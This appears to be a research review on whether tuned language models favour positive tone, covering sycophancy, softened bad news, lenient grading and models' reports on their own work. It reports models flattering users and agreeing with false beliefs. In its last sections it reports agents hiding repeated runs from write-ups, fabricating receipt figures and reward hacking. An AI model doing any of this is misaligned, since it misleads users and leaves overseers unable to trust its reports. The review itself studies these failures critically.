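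Part of the change also comes from differences in what the text says. One student wrote that the advantages of self-driving cars don't outweigh the drawbacks, so America may not be ready for them. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks don't outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion that America isn't ready. It also added a hope of benefiting from the technology. A word count would show this as more positive language, but the model had reversed a step in the argument.

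Huber and Niklaus had models rewrite essays from the same collection and found that this made the essays less positive. They used older models, different instructions and a score for the whole text instead of separate counts of positive and negative words. Scoring both sets of rewrites in both ways would show whether the studies disagree because the models wrote differently or because positivity was measured differently.

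Outside the laboratory, the effect seems small. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compared English-language petitions from before and after a website introduced an AI writing tool. Petitions became modestly more positive and less neutral. Their negative content didn't change overall, but it varied less between petitions. The later group includes everyone who had access to the tool, whether or not they used it, so the effect on AI-assisted petitions could be larger. Other changes over the same period could also have contributed to these differences.

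### Writing from the same prompt

A model writing from scratch has no human draft to influence its tone. *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* (2023) compared answers by people and ChatGPT to the same questions in English and Chinese, and found that ChatGPT's answers were more often neutral. Ha and O'Donoghue later applied two sentiment tools to texts from the same collection, and to stories that a model had based on human-written ones. They found that the machine texts were generally slightly more positive than the human texts. Both results can be right if ChatGPT wrote fewer negative answers than people did, without writing a larger number of positive ones.

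Later research hasn't settled whether AI text is more positive or more negative than human text. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025), a survey of the field, reports conflicting results on this question, but finds that AI text is consistently more neutral. AI-generated news articles contained less fear and anger than human-written ones, while AI-generated hotel reviews were more emotional than those written by people.

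Even the finding about neutrality depends on the task. *Leveraging GPT for the Generation of Multi-Platform Social Media Datasets for Research* (2024) compared real posts with imitations by GPT models. On Instagram, 29% of the real posts were neutral, compared with about 5% of the imitations. On Reddit, the imitations were neutral more often than the real posts (15–18% compared with 8%). A model asked to write an Instagram post may exaggerate whatever is typical of Instagram, in which case the post would be weak evidence of the model's tone as an assistant.

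He, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?*, had 36 models write tweets about Covid-19 and abortion, then compared the mix of emotions with that in people's tweets on the same topics. Nearly every model differed from both liberals and conservatives by more than the two groups differed from each other. GPT-3.5, which was tuned, was further from people than the base models were. But the comparison measures only how far apart two mixes of emotions are, so it doesn't show whether a model was, for example, too optimistic or too angry. Average levels of optimism and anger in the same tweets would show the direction of the difference.

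### Negative questions to GPT-4

For *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly — Until It Doesn't*, Bardol (2025) wrote 52 questions in neutral, positive and negative versions and gave them to GPT-4. Bardol reports that only about 14% of the negative prompts got negative answers, and calls this "emotional rebound".

The paper's table gives the share of negative answers to the 52 negative prompts as 11.5%, which is probably wrong. The text gives 14 negative answers to these prompts, which is 27%. The count of 14 is more likely to be right, because it is the only one that fits the total of 21 negative answers (13.5%) across all 156 prompts.

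The result also reflects the positions GPT-4 took rather than its tone. GPT-4 rated its own answers as affirmative, negative or neutral. One negative prompt called it dubious that coffee improves concentration and asked GPT-4 to agree. A flat reply that coffee does help would count as positive, although it contradicts the user and isn't cheerful. On sensitive topics such as justice and drugs, 67% of the negative prompts got negative answers, so there was little sign of a rebound there.

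No people answered the study's prompts, so it can't show that GPT-4 is more positive than people are. Most people who believe that coffee helps would presumably say so to a doubter too.

### Saying yes and saying no

People answering surveys tend to agree with whatever statement a question contains, which psychologists call acquiescence bias. Braun cites an estimate that this bias is around 10% in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025). If tuning made models more agreeable than people, we might expect models to say yes even more often.

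Braun tested five tuned models on nine tasks using legal texts. Some questions offered two options, such as whether a contract clause was "valid" or "void". Others mentioned only the first, as in "Is this clause valid?" In English, GPT-4o chose the second option 37% of the time when given both, but said "no" 63% of the time when asked only about the first. The other four models also said "no" more often than they chose the second option. In German and Polish, the models showed no common pattern.

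Braun concludes that the models favour the word "no" whatever it means, but the published counts better fit a different explanation, that the models rejected the statement more often under every wording. Braun's evidence is that "no" also seemed common when the question was "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" Answering "no" to that question amounts to choosing the first option, which GPT-4o had done 2,129 times out of 3,394. A consistent model would therefore have said "no" 2,129 times, but GPT-4o said it only 1,476 times. Braun counts this as an increase over the 1,265 times GPT-4o had chosen the second option, but "no" now meant the first option. All five models said "no" to this wording less often than consistency required.

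This is evidence against a general tendency to say yes, at least in English. It doesn't show that the models are negative, since rejecting the statement that a clause is void could favour whoever relies on the clause. The comparison with people is also indirect, because the human estimate comes from surveys, where people often report attitudes that have no correct answer, and nobody gave Braun's legal questions to people. Giving people and models the same questions, in every wording, would show whether models are less inclined to agree or whether people would also become more sceptical when reading contracts.

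## Testing the link to flattery

A chatbot that calls a weak business plan strong may favour positive answers in general or answers that agree with the user. Most tests of sycophancy can't distinguish these tendencies, because the users in them are proud of something and either tendency would lead the chatbot to praise it.

### A user who is wrongly gloomy

Testing chatbots on a user who is too pessimistic can separate positivity from flattery. Suppose the meal-kit founder closes the cash gap and assumes a realistic order rate. The plan is now sound, but the founder still calls it worthless. The table compares what three kinds of chatbot should tell this founder and one who is proud of a weak plan.

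| Chatbot | Founder is proud of a weak plan | Founder despairs of a sound plan |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Points out the flaws | Says the plan is sound |
| Generally positive | Praises the plan | Says the plan is sound |
| Agreeable | Praises the plan | Calls the plan worthless |

Researchers need to test both founders, because an accurate chatbot and a generally positive one give the gloomy founder the same answer. They should also record the verdict separately from the tone, since a chatbot can agree with a gloomy user in a very warm tone.

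A chatbot may be both generally positive and inclined to agree with the user. Suppose a plan deserves 5 out of 10, and a chatbot gives it 8 when the founder is proud and 4 when the founder is gloomy. The average of 6 is one point too high, which suggests general positivity. Each mark is two points from that average, in the direction of the founder's mood, which suggests agreement. This calculation assumes that pride and gloom affect the mark equally.

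In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment closest to this test. They asked five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to comment on maths solutions, arguments and poems. In some prompts the user claimed to like the passage or to have written it, and in others to dislike it or not to have written it. GPT-4 judged whether each comment was more positive than the one the same assistant gave when the user expressed no view.

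Comments were often more positive when the user liked the passage, and became more negative when the user disliked it. In one example, the passage correctly explained that the sun looks white from space because sunlight contains all the visible colours. Claude 2 called the argument strong when the user liked it. When the user disliked it, Claude 2 said the argument "rests on a flawed premise" and wrongly denied that sunlight is a true mix of colours.

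General positivity can't explain why an assistant would invent a fault in a good argument. An assistant might reasonably treat "I really dislike the argument" as a request to look for faults, but that wouldn't excuse inventing one. The experiment is good evidence that the assistants tend to agree with the user, but it can't show whether they were also too positive. Its measure subtracts the result for disliked passages from the result for liked ones, so any positivity an assistant shows towards both cancels out.

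*CompanionBench* (2026), a test for chatbots that offer emotional companionship, has a rule for scoring replies to users who attack themselves unfairly. The highest score goes to a reply that acknowledges the feeling and then tentatively offers another view. A reply such as "you're right, you'll never find love" gets the lowest score, but so does a cold, clinical correction, so you can't tell from the lowest score whether the chatbot agreed with the user. Counting the two kinds of failure separately would make this rule a useful gloomy-user test.

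### What human votes rewarded

Sharma and colleagues were also the first to analyse preference data for sycophancy. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of crowdworkers' votes, and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features. These included how truthful, friendly, empathetic, optimistic and polite the answers were, and how well they matched the user's beliefs and preferences. They then used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature affected the votes when the other features were equal.

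The regression treated optimism and agreement as separate features, so it could estimate how much agreeing with the user helped an answer when both answers were equally optimistic. Matching the user's views made an answer more likely to win. It was consistently among the best predictors of the votes, although an authoritative manner sometimes predicted them better. Truthful answers also won more often. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points.

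This suggests that voters liked agreement for reasons other than optimism, but the features overlapped. GPT-4 judged which answer agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs", so an answer could score well just by following a request for a vegetarian recipe. If GPT-4 also judged optimism less reliably than agreement, the regression could have attributed some of the effect of optimism to agreement. The analysis also didn't check whether users were right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did, and found that the preference for agreement was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

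In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually gave a higher score to a correction that explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The sycophantic answers were unusually persuasive because the researchers had used another reward model to pick each one from 4,096 attempts.

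The same list could provide an easy gloomy-user test. Some of the misconceptions are frightening, such as that Wi-Fi radiation can cause cancer, and others are hopeful, such as that celery juice can cure autoimmune disorders. A preference for agreement should raise the scores of sycophantic answers to both kinds, while a preference for positivity should raise them for the hopeful kind but favour corrections of the frightening kind. Sharma and colleagues grouped the misconceptions by difficulty, so someone would need to rate how pleasant each one is and compare the scores again.

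### Agreement before preference tuning

One reply to this account is that models are already sycophantic before anyone tunes them on votes. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 at the start of its reinforcement learning and infer that pretraining and instruction tuning probably contributed. Some kinds of sycophancy then increased during reinforcement learning, as Claude 2 became more likely to tailor its feedback to the user and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

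Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) review the earlier evidence in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions and that RLHF neither increased nor reduced this, so sycophancy in the early graphs grew more with model size than with RLHF. Sycophancy also grew with size in base versions of Google's PaLM, though instruction tuning increased it further. But when a blogger called nostalgebraist repeated one of Perez's tests on OpenAI's models, the base models showed little or no sycophancy, while later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user.

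Part of the disagreement may come from counting how often a model changes its answer. Suppose the log-odds of the correct option over a wrong one are 1 for a base model and 3 for a tuned model, and a user's suggestion of the wrong option lowers both by 2. Only the base model changes its answer, although the suggestion had the same effect on both. Yao and colleagues therefore measured each model's initial log-odds and the effect of the suggestion separately, using multiple-choice questions and 13 open checkpoints with about seven or eight billion parameters.

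There were two kinds of sycophancy, with different origins. Every base model shifted toward a suggestion included with the question, and shifted more when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable person. But when a user objected after the model had answered ("Are you sure? I don't think that's right"), base models mostly kept their answers. Every tuned checkpoint gave up correct answers more often than its base model did, even when the two were equally confident in them.

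These results help separate agreement from positivity because the answers are single letters. Option B isn't more cheerful than option C, so a general bias toward cheerful text wouldn't explain a switch between them. Agreement can evidently arise without a positive tone, and some of it comes from pretraining. Backing down may come from instruction tuning rather than votes, since examples of polite conversation may often include an apology after an objection.

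### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's system prompt (standing instructions the model receives with every conversation), and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

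In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributes the sycophancy to an attempt to improve the model's default personality that "focused too much on short-term feedback", and describes the resulting answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous". In a longer account on 2 May, it says it had combined several changes, involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, which had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

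A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores an agreeing answer 0.3 points lower than a correction, while the thumbs signal scores it 0.5 points higher. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.2, the agreeing answer is 0.2 points behind overall. If the weight rises to 1 and both signals stay the same, it is 0.2 points ahead. At a tuning pressure of 5, the formula for ideal RLHF would reduce a 20% share of agreeing answers to 8% in the first case and raise it to 40% in the second.

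OpenAI's tests before the release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions, which it later called "the wrong call". OpenAI judges such user trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. These trials are unlikely to expose a fault in a reward based on the same feedback, because an answer that wins thumbs-up by flattering people will do well in the trial and also earn a high reward.

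The episode suggests a tendency to agree with users more than a general positivity. OpenAI says the update flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and reinforced negative emotions. A model that favoured positive answers would probably have reassured doubtful users and calmed angry ones. But OpenAI gives no figures for how often each behaviour occurred, and it calls its explanation an early assessment. Retraining the model with every change except the thumbs signal would show how much that signal mattered.

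### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Many people ask a chatbot whether they behaved badly, a question that seldom has a factual answer. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when those actions involved deception or broke the law. The increase is relative, so if people affirmed 40% of actions, the models would affirm about 60%.

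The Decoder describes a case in which someone hung their rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. The most popular human reply on Reddit explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park hadn't provided bins.

Researchers call this social sycophancy, which *ELEPHANT* (2025) defines as excessive protection of a user's desired self-image. The study tested eight models on requests for advice. The models validated the user's emotions in 76% of cases, far more often than people did. On posts from Reddit's r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask strangers to judge their behaviour, the models on average approved of 42% of the actions that those strangers had judged wrong.

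People seem to like such answers. In the 2025 preprint of the study by Cheng and colleagues, participants who had used a sycophantic AI rated its responses higher, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. They were also less willing to repair the conflict they had discussed, possibly because the sycophantic answers mentioned the other person less often. If users like these supplied preference data, a reward model would probably learn to favor answers that take their side. But those preferences would reflect substance as well as tone, because a sycophantic answer gives the user a different verdict.

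Strangers on Reddit may also be a harsh baseline. Their replies are public and anonymous, and a friend replying in private might be kinder. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing each model with itself. Seven models saw 200 posts from the same forum, first as an unnamed narrator's account, with a request to comment on the narrator's actions, and then as a message from the user.

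The models dropped between 28% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46% (Llama 3.3) of their critical judgements when talking to the person concerned. Changes in the opposite direction were much rarer. Claude never switched from approval to criticism, but this is weak evidence because it had approved of only about 12 posts. The second prompt contained no instruction to evaluate anything, so the models may sometimes have left out criticism because nobody had clearly asked for it.

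Telling the models about the user's mood increased the gap by an average of 12.9 percentage points for a lonely user and 7.8 for a joyful one. With unpopular opinions, a user's distress or anger mainly made models more likely to avoid taking a position, and generally made them less likely to move from partial to full agreement. Neither general positivity nor a tendency to agree clearly predicts this evasion, which looks more like avoiding confrontation with someone who is upset. This is not a gloomy-user test, however, because the users were unhappy in general rather than mistaken about how bad something was.

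### Strengthening positive emotions in Claude

The most direct causal evidence linking positivity to sycophancy comes from Anthropic. Sofroniew and colleagues added or subtracted their emotion directions while Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered, a technique called steering. In the test conversations, Claude could keep its position or give in to a user, and the researchers scored its answers for sycophancy and unnecessary harshness.

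Strengthening "happy", "loving" or "calm" made Claude more sycophantic. Suppressing any of them made it less sycophantic but harsher. Strengthening "desperate", "angry" or "afraid" also made it harsher, with mixed effects on sycophancy. Steering in general can't explain the increase in sycophancy, because strengthening other emotions didn't consistently cause it.

One example comes close to a gloomy-user test. A user said that their paintings predicted the future and that they were now scared to paint disasters. Without steering, Claude politely explained that people remember coincidences and forget misses. With "loving" strengthened, it accepted the supposed gift and encouraged the user to paint sunrises and healing instead, so agreement with the false belief and positivity both increased. With "loving" suppressed, Claude rejected the belief more bluntly. With "calm" suppressed, it swore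 and told the user to see a psychiatrist immediately.

The effect of strengthening "happy" is better evidence for the claim than the effect of strengthening "loving", because "happy" is closer to general positivity. "Loving" is an attitude towards somebody, and the stories that Sofroniew and colleagues used to find its direction may well include characters who support the people they love, so strengthening it could increase agreement directly. A fuller test would strengthen "happy" and then have Claude answer users who were wrongly gloomy. If Claude corrected them more often, its earlier sycophancy probably came from positivity. If it agreed with them more often, the "happy" direction would seem to affect agreement as well.

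The experiment doesn't show that preference tuning makes models sycophantic in this way, because the researchers changed Claude's activity artificially and Anthropic's own post-training had moved Claude towards gloomier, less excited emotions. But training for warmth can have a similar effect to steering. Li, Menon and colleagues cite a 2026 study in *Nature* by Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher, which found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more likely to agree with users' false beliefs. Errors increased when users expressed sadness, particularly in the models trained for warmth.

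Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested another possible source of flattery, an AI judge that rewards a kind-sounding value. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. For each value, Claude Opus wrote one set of grading criteria that rewarded it and another that rewarded its opposite. The researchers used each set to train a copy of Llama 3.2 3B, then tested how often each copy wrongly agreed with users.

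After 1,000 training steps, models rewarded for the values averaged 39.9%, and those rewarded for the opposites averaged 36.9%. A model trained with neutral criteria scored 37.9%. Rewarding the value produced a higher score than rewarding its opposite for all 20 values, and the difference was largest for supportiveness, at about six percentage points. But some of the criteria directly rewarded agreement. Those for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided awkward corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The increase may therefore have come from how Claude Opus defined the values rather than from their pleasantness. For 20 values chosen at random, the differences went in both directions.

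### Sycophancy in newer models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 recent models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with messages designed to invite undue agreement. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, depending on the model. Making an assistant helpful therefore doesn't inevitably make it sycophantic, although these differences don't show which training methods prevented sycophancy.

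Giving a model a short profile of the user just before the message raised the rate by an average of seven percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect. If general positivity were the main cause, the match between profile and user probably would not matter so much. The profile may also have made some claims seem more plausible, because the researchers wrote each message to suit the person in the matching profile.

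A pass-or-fail verdict can miss some sycophancy. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of several generations of Google's Gemini models, gave each answer both a verdict and a sycophancy score. Nearly 19% of the answers passed but still scored 3 or more, which the audit treats as a hedged refusal. In the third generation, more sycophantic answers also tended to be less truthful, with a correlation of 0.50. Agreeing with a false belief may lead a model to invent support for it, or the judge may have marked the same sentence down on both measures.

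Measuring praise separately from agreement would help connect sycophancy with positive tone. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) uses a language model to score the strength of praise in each sentence and note whether the praise is for the person ("You're brilliant"), how they worked or what they produced. "I understand why you feel that way" doesn't count as praise because it acknowledges an emotion without evaluating anyone. If the founder's chatbot agreed that the plan is worthless but praised the founder's honesty, this method would detect the praise.

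Research on models' internal activity also suggests that sycophancy has several parts. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes sycophantic agreement from sycophantic praise and argues that they have separate causes inside models. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) examined three proposed kinds of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the text identified the kind 57.8% of the time, while the model's internal activity separated all three perfectly from the fourteenth layer onwards. But internal activity also contains information about the prompt, so if different situations produced the three kinds, the activity might distinguish the situations rather than the kinds of sycophancy.

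An easier way to separate agreement from positivity is to have users take opposite sides of the same topic. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) did this with a model playing a casual friend, and ran each side 20 times. The table shows how often the model agreed.

| Topic | Users on one side | Users on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Cats or dogs | 100% | 95% |
| Tea or coffee | 100% | 95% |
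| Remote work | 100% | 10% |
| Vegetarianism | 85% | 0% |
| Climate | 5.6% | 95% |
| Shape of the Earth | 0% | 100% |

The model agreed with almost everybody about pets and drinks, but not about the shape of the Earth, so its tendency to agree had limits. Even the results for pets don't rule out general positivity. If one user praised cats and the other praised dogs, a model biased toward pleasant statements would agree with both. A better test would have one user complain about cats and another about dogs, because an agreeable model should agree with both complaints, while a positive one should defend both animals.

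## Testing the link to softened bad news

Chatbots often have to give bad news to someone who has expressed no opinion, so they have no opinion to agree with. An answer softens bad news if it tells the reader less of it than they need to know. Tactful wording doesn't count as softening if it still conveys the unwelcome fact. An answer can soften the news by leaving that fact out, delaying it, hedging it, or outweighing it with reassurance.

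Suppose the small-business fund turns down the meal-kit founder because the business plan shows cash running out in the seventh month. The fund will not consider another application until March, and it has a chatbot write to the founder.

| Version | What the chatbot writes |
|---|---|
| Tactful | Thank you for all your work on this. I'm sorry to say that the fund has turned down your application, because the plan runs out of cash in month seven. You can apply again in March. |
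| Fact left out | Thank you for a great application. The fund hopes to see another one from you in March. |
| Fact delayed | Five paragraphs about the plan's strengths, with the refusal in the last line |
| Fact hedged | The fund may not be in a position to support the plan at this stage. |
| Fact outweighed | The fund has turned this one down, but it's a fantastic plan and you're nearly there. |

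All five versions are friendly, so measuring tone can't distinguish the tactful one from the others. Because people tend to dislike whoever brings them bad news, voters might prefer any of the other four.

### Scoring what the reader learns

To score an answer, researchers can list the facts that the reader must learn and write a question about each one, such as whether the fund accepted the application, why or why not, and when the founder can apply again. People who haven't seen the list then read the answer once, at their own pace, and respond to the questions from memory. The score is the share of facts they get right. Researchers should also ask what the founder ought to do next, because a reader who knows about the refusal but thinks the plan is nearly good enough may advise sending the same plan again in March.

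Researchers should test good news the same way. If readers of a chatbot's letters learn 90% of the good facts and 60% of the bad ones, the letters soften the bad news, but if they learn 60% of both, the letters are just uninformative. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) applies a similar comparison to product reviews. Annotators received lists of the distinct positive and negative opinions in a set of reviews and judged what share of each list a summary had kept. A summary that kept 80% of the negative opinions and 50% of the positive ones would lean negative.

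### Reviews of research papers

Peer review is a useful test because most reviewers have bad news to deliver, and people and models can judge the same paper. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, had three tuned models review 50 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The models read the same versions as the human reviewers. On ICLR's scale from 0 to 10, 4 is just below the acceptance threshold and 6 is just above it.

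| Reviewer | Average for accepted papers | Average for rejected papers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5.18 | 3.65 |
| GPT-5 | 7.29 | 6.41 |
| Qwen3-VL | 7.95 | 7.86 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.00 | 8.03 |

All three models gave papers higher scores than people did, especially rejected papers. GPT-5 could still partly distinguish good papers from bad ones, since its scores had a correlation of 0.62 with the human scores. The other two models' scores were almost unrelated to the human scores.

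GPT-5's written reviews were much less soft than its scores. They contained a median of 36 concerns, compared with 11 for people. They covered 52% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had found in the ICLR papers, while a single human reviewer typically covered 27% of those the others had found. After adjustment for length, GPT-5 and people were about equal. Across the ICLR papers and a set from the journal *Nature Communications*, GPT-5 covered 46% of the essential concerns and only 12% of the minor ones, which is the opposite of what a reviewer who avoided the worst news would do.

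An author who read all of a typical GPT-5 review, about 3,400 words, would therefore learn plenty of bad news, but the score would suggest that the paper was good enough to accept. GPT-5 also recommended an action for every weakness it raised, while people did so for 69% of theirs. Recommending an action for a fatal flaw could make it look easy to fix.

Two newer models didn't inflate their scores for weak papers. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) compared three tuned models with people on 300 ICLR papers, of which 100 were rejected, 100 were accepted as posters and 100 were accepted as talks. The table shows the median scores.

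| Reviewer | Rejected | Poster | Talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average for each paper) | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

Claude and GPT-5.4 were about as hard on rejected papers as people were, and harder on the papers accepted as talks. Gemini was more generous than people to all three groups of papers, and gave 16 of the 100 rejected papers an 8 ("accept, good paper"). All three models had the same instruction to be "positive and constructive" when summarising a paper's contribution, so it can't explain why only Gemini was so generous.

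The studies give different impressions of OpenAI's models, perhaps because GPT-5.4 is newer than GPT-5, or because the prompts differed. Fichtl and colleagues had the models fill in the review form one field at a time, whereas Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez asked for a complete review. SoundnessBench showed that the wording of a prompt can greatly change how lenient a model is. Running both review prompts on both OpenAI models would show how much of the difference comes from the prompt.

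Neither study of ICLR papers tested a base model, so they show that some tuned models inflate scores but not that tuning is the cause. SoundnessBench did test a base model, which was about as lenient as its tuned version under the standard prompt. This is a reason to doubt that preference tuning explains lenient reviews, although the evidence comes from only one model.

Score inflation seems much smaller when AI helps human reviewers instead of replacing them. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) cites an analysis of ICLR reviews in which AI-assisted reviewers scored the same papers only about 0.14 points higher than other reviewers.

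### Marks for student work

A model may give weak work too high a mark because it rarely uses the ends of the scale. Suppose it moves every mark halfway towards 60. An essay that deserves 40 gets 50, which softens the bad news, but an essay that deserves 80 gets 70. A model with a general positive bias would raise both marks.

Some studies of essay marking have found this avoidance of extremes. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Wetzler and colleagues, in which machines marked weak psychology essays more leniently than instructors did and strong ones more harshly. In *MAGIC* (2025), Google's Gemma 3 12B gave essays for the GRE, an American admissions test, marks near the middle of the range, while people used the full range. *MAGIC* also reports some grade inflation.

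But avoiding extremes can't explain every generous score. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) grouped research papers by a human reviewer's rating. In every group, reviews written entirely by a language model had substantially higher scores than human reviews, and the model's scores hardly rose with quality. If the model had only been avoiding extremes, it should have scored the best papers lower than people did.

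Other models mark more harshly than people. *Teaching Astronomy with Large Language Models* (2025) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash with a human grader on four homework assignments. Both models gave most students lower marks than the human did and spread the marks further apart. When the human's average marks for two students differed by one point, Claude's differed by about 1.6 points and Gemini's by about 1.4. Homework questions often have right answers, which may leave less room for generosity than an essay does. The human grader may also have been lenient, since people tend to give higher marks when the marks have consequences.

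Models can also agree closely with people. On Estonia's national school-leaving essays, *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) found that model scores always stayed within the range of the human raters' scores. These marking studies compare models with people rather than with the models' base versions, so they can't show whether tuning made the marks kinder or harsher.

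### Summaries of reviews and interviews

If models soften bad news, their summaries should lose criticism more often than praise. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) tested four models on Amazon product reviews and news interviews, and checked whether each summary was more positive or negative than its source. For the reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, which happened in 6.2–7.4% of summaries by Llama models and GPT-3.5 Turbo and in 21.2% of those by Phi-3 Mini. For the interviews, 7.3–8.6% of summaries changed from neutral to negative, and slightly more changed from negative to neutral.

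These results look more like a narrowing of tone than a softening of bad news. But the product-review figures also depend on how many of the sources were positive. Suppose 80 of 100 sources are positive and 10 are negative. If seven of the positive sources and three of the negative ones get neutral summaries, the model has toned down fewer than a tenth of the positive sources but nearly a third of the negative ones.

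A summary can also leave out an important fact without changing its overall tone. If reviewers complain that a kettle leaks and that its handle gets hot enough to burn them, a summary that mentions only the leak is still negative. Checking which complaints the summary keeps would catch the omission. The study compared summaries with their sources, not tuned models with base models, so it can't show what tuning contributed to the changes.

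### Models' reports on their own work

When a model carries out a task itself, the bad news may be its own failure. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each of graphics processor time to invent a new training technique. Epoch compared the results with a technique that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's achieved about 15% of the human technique's gain, after Epoch adjusted for how much Sol's technique slowed training.

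Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave chance more opportunities to produce a good score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up didn't mention them at all. Owen and Bye say the write-ups weren't directly untrue, but didn't explain that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both. This is softening by omission, because a reader would think the techniques were new and worked. To learn whether the models oversold their work more than people do, Epoch would need write-ups by human researchers whose techniques had also failed.

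Some agents go further and invent results. eWeek's *AI Agents vs Human Workers* describes an agent that couldn't read the numbers in images of receipts, so it made up plausible ones and entered them in a spreadsheet.

Developers' own tests suggest that this kind of dishonesty has become less common in some newer models. In its May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports that the model is much less likely than any earlier Claude model to fail to report flawed code. According to Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, that model was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, meaning excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing ones. These comparisons are between finished models, so they don't isolate the effect of preference tuning.

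Models may also overrate their work when they compare it with someone else's. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch tried six models on its own work tasks. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, yet models preferred their own output to better human work. A general positive bias can't easily explain this preference, because a model that overrated both pieces equally would still rank the better one first.

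Favouritism is a more likely explanation. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng describe models that score their own texts above others that people consider equally good. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), model reviewers preferred papers written by language models in 66% of pairings and human-written papers in 26%. Some of that gap could arise if the models wrote better papers, so *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) uses tasks with verifiable answers to separate bias from quality. Epoch's result is harder to explain by quality because the human work was better.

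### Rewards for looking finished

Models may overstate their success because training rewards work that looks finished. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a report of success, 0 for an honest report of failure, and −1 for a false report of success that it catches. If it catches 30% of false reports, they average 0.4 points (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1), so training will favour them over honest reports of failure. That advantage disappears only when the grader catches at least half of them. Training can therefore encourage false reports of success even if the grader has no preference for a positive tone.

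Owen and Bye think the repeated training runs were probably reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the developers didn't intend. They say it is unclear how much of the behaviour was deliberate and how much was confusion. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 says the model tends to reason about how its outputs will be graded, although the effects on its behaviour seemed modest. The later card for Claude Mythos 5 reports significant rates of such reasoning and says the model doesn't always put it into words. The cards are evidence that models take grading into account, but not that doing so caused any particular misleading report.

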